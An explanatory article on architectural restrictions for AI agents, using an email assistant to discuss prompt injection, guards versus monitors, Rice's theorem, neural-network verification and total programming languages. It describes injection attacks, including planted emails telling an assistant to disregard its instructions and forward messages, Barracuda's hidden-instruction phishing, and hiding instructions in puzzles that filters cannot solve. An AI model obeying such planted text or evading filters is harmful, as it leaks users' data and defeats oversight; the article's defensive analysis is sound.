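# Architectural limits on what a learned system can compute or do

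## What can be restricted in a learned system, and where

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. The best-known examples are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants. Training can make a model likely to behave well, but it sets no firm limit on what the model does. An architectural restriction is a limit that holds because of how the system is built, whatever it learned in training. For example, a model with no internet connection cannot upload a file, even if its training made it inclined to. The ideas behind these restrictions come mostly from older fields, including computability theory, programming-language design and computer security. How much a restriction achieves depends on where in the system it sits and whether it is meant to limit what the system can compute or what it can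 do.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) analyses an assistant that can read a mailbox, summarise messages and send email. A user might ask it to report the status of Project A, tell regular collaborators about next week's holiday, or answer an incoming email with information from other recent ones. An attacker might want it to leak confidential messages, write to colleagues in the user's name, or hide an important email in a folder nobody opens. To try any of this, the attacker only has to send the user an email. Such assistants are already consumer products. *Claude can help manage your email inbox* (Egbon, 2026) warns users against letting Anthropic's Claude send messages without their approval.

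### The agent loop

The model inside the assistant only produces text. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop and does everything else. Here, an agent is a language model in such a loop that can request tool calls and read their results. A tool call is an action, such as sending an email, that the model requests and the surrounding software carries out. If the user wants a summary of recent emails about Project X sent to a manager, the loop runs as follows:

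1. The application sends the model the user's request, together with a description of the available tools (here a mail search and a send function) and the arguments that each one takes.
2. The model outputs text. The format shows whether this is an answer for the user or a tool call. In this case it is a request to search the mailbox for "Project X".
3. The application decides whether to run the search and, if so, runs it with its own code.
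4. The application adds the result, which is the text of the emails, to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model outputs its next request, to send a summary to the manager's address, and the application again decides. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer in place of a tool call.

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own, and other software carries out its requests. For some tools, including web search and code execution, that software runs on Anthropic's servers, which usually notify the developer's application only afterwards. A developer who wants to check every action has to know which tools work this way.

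Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) write the loop as a short algorithm in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. A component called the planner receives the latest message and returns one of three actions: query the model, call a tool, or finish. Their basic planner passes on every tool call that the model requests, but the loop also allows a planner that refuses some of them.

The danger enters at step 4, where text written by strangers joins the conversation. One of the Project X emails might contain an instruction to disregard the assistant's existing instructions and forward the newest message to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that the agent reads to redirect it. David C explains why the problem is so hard to fix in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security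 Centre. For years, databases were vulnerable to a similar attack, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Developers can stop that attack by passing the text in a slot that the database engine never interprets as a command. A language model has no such slot. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, which includes both the user's request and the stranger's email. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

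In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary on the paper of the same name, Willison (2025) tells designers to assume that anyone who gets text into the prompt controls everything the model outputs next, including tool calls. This is a worst case, since training can lower the chance that a model follows planted text. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found attackers' emails containing both a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to list a change of payment details as a priority. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

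### Three places for a restriction

A designer can restrict the mailbox assistant inside the network, in the language the model uses to write its actions, or in the tools and permissions around it.

The network is the trained model itself. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the input passes through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. This depth limits how many steps can happen one after another, however much arithmetic runs in parallel. To take more steps in sequence, the model has to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, and reread it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) studies the longest computation that can take place between one human-readable point and the next. The paper's upper bound on this computation grows only with the logarithm of the text's length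 in an ordinary transformer, but in proportion to the length in a network with recurrence, meaning components that carry an internal state from each token to the next. Precision matters too, because a number with more bits can hold more information. Brown-Cohen and colleagues fix the number of bits and note that a network with far more of them would need a separate evaluation. Other theorists have proved that transformers of limited depth and precision cannot solve certain problems without a chain of thought.

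The action language determines what a model can express in a request. The narrowest kind is a menu of ready-made actions, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action-selector pattern. OpenAI's *Function calling* allows more than a menu. A developer defines each function by a schema, a machine-readable template for its arguments, so the model can fill in a recipient and a message. One such call cannot express "do this for every contact", but the agent loop can repeat the call until every contact has an email, unless the application limits the number of calls. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* lets the model write JavaScript programs, with loops and conditions, that call tools. Other languages fall between single function calls and full programs, and allow only repetition that is certain to stop.

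OpenAI's JavaScript feature also shows why the action language is worth keeping separate from the tools. The language can express almost any computation, but the programs run without direct network access or a general-purpose file system, and they reach outside systems only through tools the developer has enabled. Similarly, the mailbox assistant could have a tool for drafting emails but none for sending them, or a sending tool that works only for addresses within the company or only after the user approves. Software can also label data with who may read it or who may have influenced it, and make permissions depend on those labels.

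None of these settings is as safe as it looks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant that can write only to internal addresses can still ask a colleague to approve something dangerous. Requiring the user's approval would stop many attacks, but even a careful user may overlook data hidden in non-printing characters.

Writers on AI often use "capability" for anything a model is good at, but the word has an older and narrower meaning in computer security. Here, *ability* means what a model is competent to do, and a *capability* is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants access to it. For example, an assistant might have the ability to write a convincing fraudulent email to the accounts department but have no capability for sending mail to anyone except the user's manager.

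### Computing and doing

Sending a harmful email takes almost no computation. To forward a confidential message to an attacker, the model has to name a tool, copy an address and copy some text. Any network that can summarise a mailbox can do that, so limits on depth or precision offer no protection unless they are severe enough to make the assistant useless. Even a model that could compute anything would send nothing if no software carried out its requests. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model could describe sending an email but would need a tool to send it.

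Few products are completely isolated, though. Even an assistant with no tools for acting shows its summaries to a person, who may act on them. The hidden text in Barracuda's invoice was meant to make the assistant mislead an employee into making the payment, so removing the send function would not have stopped the attack.

Limits on computation can still matter for harms that need long planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, some planning problems are too hard for low-depth circuits. A model facing such a problem would have to put part of its reasoning into text, where a person or another program could read it and might notice a plan. To prevent the harm, someone would still have to act on what they noticed, or the software would have to block the tool call that carries out the plan.

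In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) similarly favour controlling an agent's actions at the system's boundary over judging the text that requests them. They base this on the distinction between a guard, which judges an output or a program before anyone uses it, and a monitor, which sees each action of a running program before it happens and can block it. A monitor that sees every action can enforce a policy without error if the policy simply lists forbidden actions. For the mailbox assistant, it is easy to check whether an address is on a list, but much harder to check whether a paragraph will lead its reader to do something harmful.

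### Why learned systems resist the usual methods

A programmer who wants to know when an ordinary mail program sends email can look for the lines of code that do so. A language model has no such lines, only a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. They warn that the gap between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it may widen as models grow. Analysis of ordinary code has limits too, because by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide, for every program, a non-trivial question about what the program does. But programmers can write code that a reviewer can follow, while training puts no comparable order into the weights.

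The other difficulty is that these systems are useful because they handle requests nobody listed beforehand. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a furniture shop's customer-service chatbot that compares each request with a list of approved ones and acts only on a close match. The chatbot refuses even a harmless request if the developers did not think of it and nothing on the list resembles it.

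For the mailbox assistant they consider a looser design, in which the model commits to a plan before it reads any email. They expect most requests to work almost as well this way, because the choice of steps should rarely depend on what strangers write. The holiday notice already needs a flexible plan, since the number of recipients is unknown at the start. The protection is also partial. A planted instruction can no longer add a step, but it may still change the recipient or wording of an email that the plan includes.

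Some tasks do not allow a fixed plan. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls and final answer works for all the data the agent might find. Their example is a request to complete today's items on a to-do list, where the agent has to read the list to know what to do. A rule that keeps data from influencing the next action would block planted instructions, but it would also block this task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models. They propose building agents for narrower purposes instead. They made this judgement in June 2025, but it rests more on the lack of a boundary between instructions and data than on the skill of that year's models.

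### What a guarantee consists of

A guarantee has three parts: a property, the assumptions under which it holds, and a trusted base, meaning the components that must work correctly for it to hold. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) provides an unusually clear example. It verifies PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, using Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker. The method assumes that the model may return any action of the permitted type. The proof must then show that, for every such action, the surrounding software produces only effects that the policy allows.

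In the mailbox case, the property might be that no email goes to an address outside the user's contacts. The main assumption, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, is that every externally visible effect passes through the interface that the proof covers. If a plug-in opened its own network connection, the proof would remain correct, but the email would still go out. The trusted base includes the policy, the definitions that connect the formal description to the running software, and Dafny with its compiler, but not the model, so a more skilful model does not weaken the guarantee. The property covers only actions, their arguments and the state of the system, so an assistant that sent the manager a false summary of Project X would still comply with it.

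Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the cases they cover. An empirical guarantee covers the inputs someone tested, a distributional one covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and a universal one covers every possible action. They classify their own method as universal and training methods as distributional at best. The ranking is fair, but a universal guarantee still depends on effect exclusivity, which someone has to establish by inspecting the deployed system.

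The machine-checked proofs of seL4, a small operating-system core, rely on many assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists among them the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that behaves as the formal model predicts. The proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing, so secrets might still leak through how long an operation takes. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, stress that any such proof is about a formal model, not directly about the machine. They cite the Spectre attack, which became public in January 2018. Processors ran instructions before it was known whether they were needed, and this changed their memory caches in ways that a natural model of the code would have ruled out. They still consider proofs valuable because proofs narrow the search for failures to the assumptions. Understanding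 what a proof guarantees can also take effort. They report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it.

Different kinds of evidence about restrictions support different conclusions. A theorem covers every case within its model, which is why seL4's developers say that proof, unlike testing, can show the absence of bugs. But a theorem may not establish how often errors occur. Amer and colleagues prove that for some policies every guard errs on infinitely many outputs, but their result sets no minimum average error rate. Measurements of trained models show what particular models do on particular inputs, and a model that fails a test may still have an ability that the test did not bring out. In a controlled experiment, researchers can compare two agent designs on the same tasks and attribute the difference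 in results to the restriction, but only for the attacks they included. Deployment records show which assumptions failed in real use, but they rarely yield an attack success rate because they seldom count the attacks that failed.

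## What Rice's theorem rules out, and what it leaves possible

Suppose the mailbox assistant writes a short program for each request. Its owner wants a checker that can tell, before the program runs, whether it will ever send mail to an outside address. Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, shows that no checker can answer this correctly for every program. Several writers have drawn conclusions about AI safety from the theorem, and some of these go well beyond what it proves.

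### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm does this correctly in every case. In the usual proof, one assumes that such an algorithm exists and uses it to build a program, D. D runs the algorithm on D's own code, then loops forever if the algorithm predicts that D will stop, and stops if it predicts that D will loop. The prediction is wrong either way, so the algorithm cannot exist. A question is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

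Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about what programs do. It states that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable. A property is semantic if it concerns what a program does rather than how its text is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. For example, whether a program will send anything is undecidable, although it is easy to check whether its text contains the word "send".

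Rice's original version judges programs by the results they return. Amer and colleagues restate it for actions, because a program can send a harmful email without ever returning a result. Their proof is easy to follow in the mailbox case. Suppose a perfect checker exists, and take any machine M that may or may not halt. Now write this program:

1. Simulate M step by step, sending nothing.
2. If the simulation ends, forward the newest message to an outside address.

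The program sends the forbidden email exactly when M halts. Writing it is mechanical, however complicated M is. Anyone with the checker could therefore solve the halting problem by writing this program for M and running the checker on it. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists. The same argument works when step 2 is any other behaviour that has the property in question, as long as a program that does nothing lacks it. If a program that does nothing has the property, the argument works for the opposite property.

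Harmful programs are easier to list than safe ones. A computer that runs all programs side by side, a few more steps at a time, will eventually find every one that sends the forbidden email. Amer and colleagues prove that no procedure can list all the safe programs without also listing harmful ones. A computer can list every proof in a given formal system, and so every program that the system proves safe. If the system proves only true statements, that list must leave out some safe programs, and anyone who runs only programs proved safe will have to reject them.

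According to Amer and colleagues, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the same reduction in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) to ask whether a machine will harm humans. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to language models that write code, and concluded that no filter can reliably detect which of the programs behave impermissibly. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because their outputs and memory are finite, but they cite the long struggle to detect malware as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too.

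### Guards and monitors

A guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, and *exact* if it also passes every permitted one. A guard that blocks everything is sound but useless. Amer and colleagues prove that, for a language model that could produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can tell for every string whether the policy forbids it.

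If an algorithm can decide whether the policy forbids any given string, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, we can use it to decide whether the policy forbids any given string. We search the model's prompts and random choices until we find a combination that produces the string, then apply the guard to the result. The search must end because the model can produce every string.

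Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many strings. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could make it exact by adding a list of exceptions, and the policy would be decidable. A sound guard never allows a harmful string, so it must block infinitely many harmless ones. Random choices do not help, because any randomised guard is wrong at least half the time on some string.

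It is enough that the model can write every program the reduction uses. In the mailbox case, this means that for any machine M, the model can write a simulator for M followed by one line that sends an email.

These infinitely many errors could still be very rare in use. Amer and colleagues show that, for any pattern of use, there is a sound guard that blocks harmless outputs arbitrarily rarely. Such a guard can use a finite set of outputs that covers nearly all use, passing the permitted outputs in that set and blocking everything else. If the policy is undecidable, however, no single algorithm can produce such lists of permitted outputs.

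A guard with a low average error can also fail often against attackers, because they choose their cases. Suppose one use in a hundred comes from an attacker, and one attack in ten gets a forbidden output past the guard. The expected loss per use is then at least a thousandth of the damage from one such output, however well the guard does with ordinary users.

A policy that bans a list of phrases is decidable. A policy that forbids exactly the false statements of ordinary arithmetic is undecidable, but it becomes decidable if the statements use only addition. A policy against text that would lead its reader to do harm is undecidable for an idealised reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues warn that this last result is not a theorem about persuading people.

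A monitor does not have to predict whether M will halt, which is the difficulty in the mailbox proof. If the program reaches its second step and tries to send the email, the monitor checks the address against a list and stops the program. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can recognise the forbidden sequences of actions. A plain list of forbidden actions always meets this condition, as long as the monitor can see and stop every action.

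The problem recurs when the harm lies in what the program delivers. Suppose the assistant emails a script to the manager, and both the action and the address are permitted. Whether the email is harmful depends on what the script will do when the manager runs it, and the monitor would have to work that out from the script's text. Amer and colleagues prove that no monitor can be exact for a policy of this kind. A second monitor, on the manager's computer, could still stop the script when it tries an action on a list of forbidden ones.

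Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterises the policies that a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run and halting it when necessary. As Basin (2012) summarises the result, such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties. A safety property can be judged from the sequence of actions in a single run, and a run that complies with it must also comply at every point along the way. "Send nothing outside the company after opening a confidential message" is a safety property, because a monitor can record what the program has opened. "Answer every customer eventually" does not qualify, because at no point has the program definitely broken the rule. A monitor also cannot enforce a ban on letting secrets influence outgoing mail, because detecting influence requires comparing runs that had different secrets, and a monitor observes only one run.

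*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, adds a further method, in which software rewrites a program before it runs. A rewriter for the mailbox could insert an address check before every send instruction. Like a monitor, it does not need to know whether M halts. The paper also anticipates the theorem about guards. Amer and colleagues report that it shows that analysis of a program's text can enforce a property if and only if the property is decidable. Hamlen's doctoral dissertation proves that rewriting can enforce more policies than all other known approaches combined. It also describes a working rewriter for Microsoft's .NET platform, with a formal proof that the rewritten code satisfies the policy.

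### Ways around the theorem

Rice's theorem applies only to algorithms that must give the right answer about every possible program, so a designer who can accept less has several options.

Rice's theorem still allows a sound check that is stricter than necessary. The mailbox checker could accept a program only if every recipient's address appears in its text and is on an approved list. This takes almost no time and lets nothing forbidden through. But it also rejects the program in the proof when M never halts and the program is harmless, as well as a useful program that looks up the user's regular collaborators and sends each of them the holiday notice. How much this strictness limits the assistant depends on what people want it to do, which can't be derived from a theorem.

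Another option is to restrict the programs. Amer and colleagues note that if every program stops within a number of steps that can be computed from its text, a checker can find out whether a program is harmful by running it. The checker would use a dummy send function so that no real mail goes out. Some programming languages guarantee that every program stops. Restricting only the format of programs doesn't help if they can still compute everything they could before.

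Guaranteeing that a program stops on every input does not make it decidable whether the program behaves well on all of them. Consider a program that takes a number n, simulates M for n steps, and sends the forbidden email if M has halted by then. It stops for every n, but deciding whether some n leads to the email requires deciding whether M halts, which is undecidable. A checker can test the program on the input at hand, but it cannot, in general, clear such programs for all inputs in advance unless the inputs are limited too.

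A limit on output length makes every policy decidable in principle, because a model that stops after a fixed number of characters has finitely many possible outputs. An exact guard could be a table with an entry for each output. For outputs of 1,000 characters from a 64-character alphabet, the table would need 2^6000 entries, far too many to store. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for a policy that is undecidable without a length limit, no algorithm can produce the correct table when given the limit.

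Finally, Rice's theorem allows someone to prove a property of one particular program. If a mail program has a single send instruction with the manager's address written into it, a short proof shows where its mail goes. The proofs about seL4 are far longer, but the theorem allows these too. Programmers can write a program so that its proof is manageable, whereas the program in the mailbox argument was constructed only to be as hard to judge as M.

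### The cost of checking a fixed network

A trained network with fixed weights is a single program, and the simplest networks always finish their computation, so many questions about them are decidable. Bollig (2026) proves this in *Verification of Neural Networks* for networks built from ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise.

The proof turns the network into a formula. For each neuron, the formula states that the output equals the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The formula belongs to linear real arithmetic, a logic of real numbers with addition, multiplication by constants and comparison, and an algorithm can decide whether any statement in this logic is true. The algorithm can determine, for example, whether a small change to an image can alter its classification, whether a loan decision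 can depend on the applicant's gender, or whether a small network always agrees with a larger one.

Even when a question about a neural network is decidable, answering it may take a lot of computation. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given range leads to an output in a given range. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Such a method would also quickly solve many other problems that people believe to be hard.

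Most of the difficulty comes from not knowing which neurons will be active. Once we know that, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve efficiently. But each neuron doubles the number of possible combinations of active and inactive neurons, so 300 neurons have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

To show that the problem is this hard, Sälzer and Lange start from a standard logic puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, such as "A or B or not C". They build a network with one input per variable and small groups of neurons that compute "or" and "not". The last neuron counts how many conditions hold. An algorithm that could quickly tell whether this count can reach the total number of conditions would also solve 3SAT quickly.

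There is a catch, because the network's inputs are real numbers and might take values between false (0) and true (1). An earlier proof by Katz and colleagues had a faulty component at this point. Sälzer and Lange replace it with one that computes

z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

The result, z, is zero only when x is 0 or 1, so requiring z = 0 for every input rules out all values in between. The problem stays hard even for networks with a single layer and a single output.

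NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to check. But in 2021, Sälzer and Lange reported that every known algorithm for the problem scaled badly to networks of the size people use.

Transformers raise a further difficulty because their inputs vary in length. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simplified transformer that accepts or rejects texts, and prove that deciding whether it accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete. This puts the problem among the hardest that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Under standard assumptions, the time needed is doubly exponential in the size of the transformer. A small transformer can check a count that runs up to 2^(2^N), so the shortest text it accepts may be too long for any real context window. If the length is limited, each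 text is easy to test, but there are still exponentially many to test.

Numerical precision can determine whether a problem is undecidable or only hard. Bollig shows that the corresponding question is undecidable for recurrent networks that calculate with exact numbers. But Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that a network whose state consists of D numbers of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states, so an algorithm can in principle explore them all.

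*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) also concerns limits on computing time. It shows, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones before they reach it. The construction hides the harmful instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The paper also proves a related result for filters on outputs, which holds even when the filter has more time than the model.

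Ball and colleagues prove that some models defeat every efficient filter. They conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model, which is a stronger claim. They concede that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. Their results also concern judging text. If a hidden instruction tells the mailbox assistant to write to an attacker, the assistant still has to request a tool call, and a monitor can read the address in that request without solving any puzzle.

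### The dispute over systems that must halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue that the architecture should guarantee alignment, because Rice's theorem rules out a general method for verifying that an arbitrary AI model is aligned. Designers would start with a few components proven to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They could build an unlimited number of systems guaranteed to have the property this way, without having to verify arbitrary models.

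Melo and colleagues' main example adds a judge to the model, a program that checks the input and the model's output and either approves or rejects the output. If it rejects the output, the system returns a harmless default answer instead. This works only if the model halts, since otherwise the judge never receives an output. A single pass through an ordinary network always halts, and software already cuts off a language model's answer after a fixed number of tokens. An agent loop might run forever, so Melo and colleagues propose a counter, or some other built-in mechanism, that forces the whole system into a final state it cannot leave. They suggest only about 32 such states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one.

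The judge is a guard, so the guarantee is only as good as the judge. A judge that compares addresses is easy to write, but one that must predict what an attached script will do runs into Rice's theorem again. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

Melo and colleagues also claim too much for halting. They write that once it is decidable whether a system halts, its other non-trivial properties, including alignment, become decidable as well. The program that simulates M for n steps is a counterexample, because it always halts, yet no algorithm can decide in general whether some input makes it send the forbidden email. In their own example, alignment is decidable both because the network always halts and because its input has a fixed length of L bits, which leaves 2^L inputs to check. They are clear, though, that even decidable alignment is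 only a starting point, since a system that always halts can still be misaligned.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) replies to a later version of their argument. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can check any one finite system, but objects that a certificate for one system does not carry over to the next, and that a general AI that rewrites itself could become any finite system. A guarantee for all finite systems at once would require an algorithm that decides which logical statements hold in every finite structure. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can even list those statements. His proof is also based on the halting problem. It represents a machine's run as a finite grid of times and memory cells, and a grid that records a complete run exists exactly when the machine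 halts.

Gumbau Mezquita derives a trilemma from this, that no verifier can be sound, complete (certifying every safe system) and tractable at once. The obstacle is the amount of computation required for a single finite system, and undecidability for all finite systems together. The trilemma is a fair summary of the limits, but it still allows verifiers that give up one of the three properties. For example, the mailbox checker that accepts only approved addresses written out in the text is sound and fast, but incomplete by design.

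The larger claim is about systems that modify themselves. Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and asks whether the successor has the same safety status as the original. For rules that turn some safe programs unsafe, and that meet a few technical conditions, Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can answer this for every program. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program *already known to be safe* will still be safe after its next change. On this view, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate, and such a system is no longer general. Gumbau Mezquita calls this the safety-generality dichotomy.

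The conclusion does not follow from the theorem. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it returns an answer for every input, and the change makes it answer only when the input is 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that the original program is safe also knows that the modified program is not. The only undecidable question in the example is whether the original program is safe.

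The conclusion is true for other rules. Suppose "safe" means halting on input 0, and the new version of a program does on each input n what the old version did on n + 1. A program known to halt on 0 then stays safe only if it also halts on 1, which no algorithm can decide in general. So whether the dichotomy holds depends on how the system changes.

Even where Rice's theorem holds, it concerns an algorithm that must give a verdict on every program. A designer can ask for less by having the system keep its current version unless a proposed new one comes with a formal proof that it has the required property. A small, fixed checker then verifies the proof. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is mechanical and always finishes. If the first version is safe and the proof system proves only true statements, every later version is safe as well, however much its behaviour changes. The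 system doesn't need to decide whether an arbitrary change is safe, because it rejects any change that lacks a proof.

Gumbau Mezquita discusses a similar scheme, called proof-carrying code, and objects that the system would lose legitimate actions whose proofs are too complex. This is correct, and some safe changes will have no proof at all, because no procedure can list all safe programs. Another objection is that rechecking the system after each change is not guaranteed, in general, to give the right answer. This is a problem for a procedure that must always reach a verdict, but a proof checker can reject a change without deciding whether it is safe. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that the theorem may not apply if the system can choose only from a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though this would reduce its ability to improve itself.

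Such a scheme faces serious practical obstacles. Someone has to state the property formally, which is possible for "no mail leaves the company" and far harder for "the system is aligned". Proofs about large networks face the difficulties described above. The checker also has to be protected from changes by the system. If the system could replace its own checker, it would need to prove the new one trustworthy. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the AI system could not fully justify its proof rules by using those same rules.

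A simpler approach for properties of actions is to prove them about the software around the model, as Moon and Varshney do. The guarantee would then hold even if the network changed completely, as long as the model could not alter or bypass that software.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervision by other AI systems leads to an endless regress, because a supervisor weaker than the system observes only part of its behaviour and can miss violations, while an equally powerful supervisor needs a supervisor of its own. This is a problem for a supervisor that judges a system from its behaviour on a sample of inputs. But a monitor on the send function checks every email that the assistant tries to send, and it needs no general intelligence to compare an address with a list. This monitor would not help if the harm lay in what the email said.

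## Languages that cannot express every program

Rice's theorem assumes a language that can express anything a computer can compute. A language designer can avoid this assumption by leaving out the features that let a program run forever. Every program in the language then stops, and some questions that no algorithm can answer for programs in general become easy. The number of such questions depends on how much the designer leaves out.

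### Loops with a fixed count

In 1967, Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs*, described a language now known as LOOP. Its programs work on whole numbers stored in registers, which are named slots with no limit on size. A program can copy a register, add one to it, set it to zero, or repeat a block of instructions. "LOOP X" repeats the block as many times as the number in X when the loop begins. Changing X inside the block doesn't affect the count, so this program doubles X and stops:

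```
LOOP X
    X = X + 1
END
```

The LOOP language has no loop that continues until a condition holds, so every program halts on every input. LOOP programs can still multiply, raise numbers to powers and find the hundredth prime. Meyer and Ritchie prove that they compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, which are built from simple arithmetic and may compute each value from the previous one. The best-known computable function outside this class is Ackermann's, which eventually outgrows every function a LOOP program can compute.

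A checker can also work out a limit on a program's running time from its text. Let f₁(x) = 2x, and let each later function apply the previous one x times, starting from 1. Then f₂(x) = 2^x, and f₃(x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. If a program has k instructions and loops nested n deep, applying fₙ k times to its largest input gives an upper limit on the number of steps it takes.

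Other questions about LOOP programs are undecidable. Meyer and Ritchie prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a program with loops nested three or more deep runs in a lower class of running times than expected from its nesting depth. With a send instruction added, LOOP can also express the program that simulates M for n steps before it decides whether to send the forbidden email, so no algorithm can always tell whether any input makes a LOOP program send that email.

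### The same task with and without a bound

Suppose the user wants the holiday notice to go to everyone in an address book, which the mail server delivers in pages of at most 50 addresses. The assistant could write an open-ended loop:

```
while the server offers another page:
    fetch the page
    send the notice to each address on it
```

Or it could fix the number of rounds in advance:

```
repeat 20 times:
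    if the server offers another page:
        fetch the page
        send the notice to each address on it
```

A checker cannot conclude from the text of the open-ended loop that the program stops, or calculate a maximum number of emails. Both depend on the server, which might offer pages forever because of a fault or an attack. If the loop is limited to 20 rounds, the program fetches at most 20 pages whatever the server does. It then sends at most 20 × 50 = 1,000 emails, provided the software enforces the page size of 50. If the owner allows only 500 emails per request, the checker can reject the program before it sends any.

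The drawback is that some people won't get the notice if the address book has 21 pages. The program could instead get the number of pages from the server and loop that many times. It would still be certain to stop once it had the number, but the limit on emails would again depend on the server.

### Total functional programming

*Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (Turner, 1995) proposed a total language, one in which every program terminates, that is more practical than LOOP for writing real software. A functional program consists of equations that define functions, and it repeats steps through recursion, where a function calls itself. Turner allows a function to call itself only on a part of its own input, such as the rest of a list after the first item. Every built-in operation must return a result for every input, so 0/0 is defined as 0. Another rule excludes certain self-referential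 data types that would make endless computation possible again. As a result, an expression that should produce a whole number always does.

Functions in Turner's language can take other functions as inputs, which makes it more powerful than LOOP. It can express Ackermann's function and every function provably total in first-order arithmetic. Programmers have to rewrite some algorithms, however. Quicksort breaks the recursion rule, for example, but a tree-based sort that makes the same comparisons obeys it. Turner estimated that about 80% of everyday algorithms already obey the rule, though Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor was hard to express naturally. As a last resort, a programmer who can compute a limit on an algorithm's running time can add a counter that starts at the limit and falls with each call.

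An assistant that handles one request after another is not supposed to terminate. *Total Functional Programming* (Turner, 2004) accommodates such programs by separating data, which is finite, from codata, which may be infinite. A program may produce an endless stream of replies, but the rules in the 1995 paper require it to deliver some output before it continues the stream. This excludes a program that stops producing output but computes forever.

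### Datalog and finite automata

Datalog, a language for querying databases, also limits how long a program can take. A Datalog program is a set of rules that derive new facts from stored ones. One rule might state that members of a project team may read the project's email, and another that anyone who may read it can pass this permission to a deputy. Rules can refer to their own results, as the deputy rule does, but they cannot create new names or numbers. A company of n people therefore has at most n facts stating that a person may read the email. The computer applies the rules in rounds and stops when a round adds no facts. Every earlier round adds at least one, so there can be at most n of them.

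If a rule links k people out of n, there are n^k possible facts. For a fixed program, the running time therefore grows only polynomially with the amount of data. A checker can list exactly who may read the email and estimate beforehand how long this will take. Plain Datalog cannot do arithmetic or construct new text. With negation and an ordering of the data, it can express every yes-or-no query that a computer can answer in polynomial time, which follows from work by Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi in 1982. Even for plain Datalog, no algorithm can always decide whether two programs give the same answers on every database.

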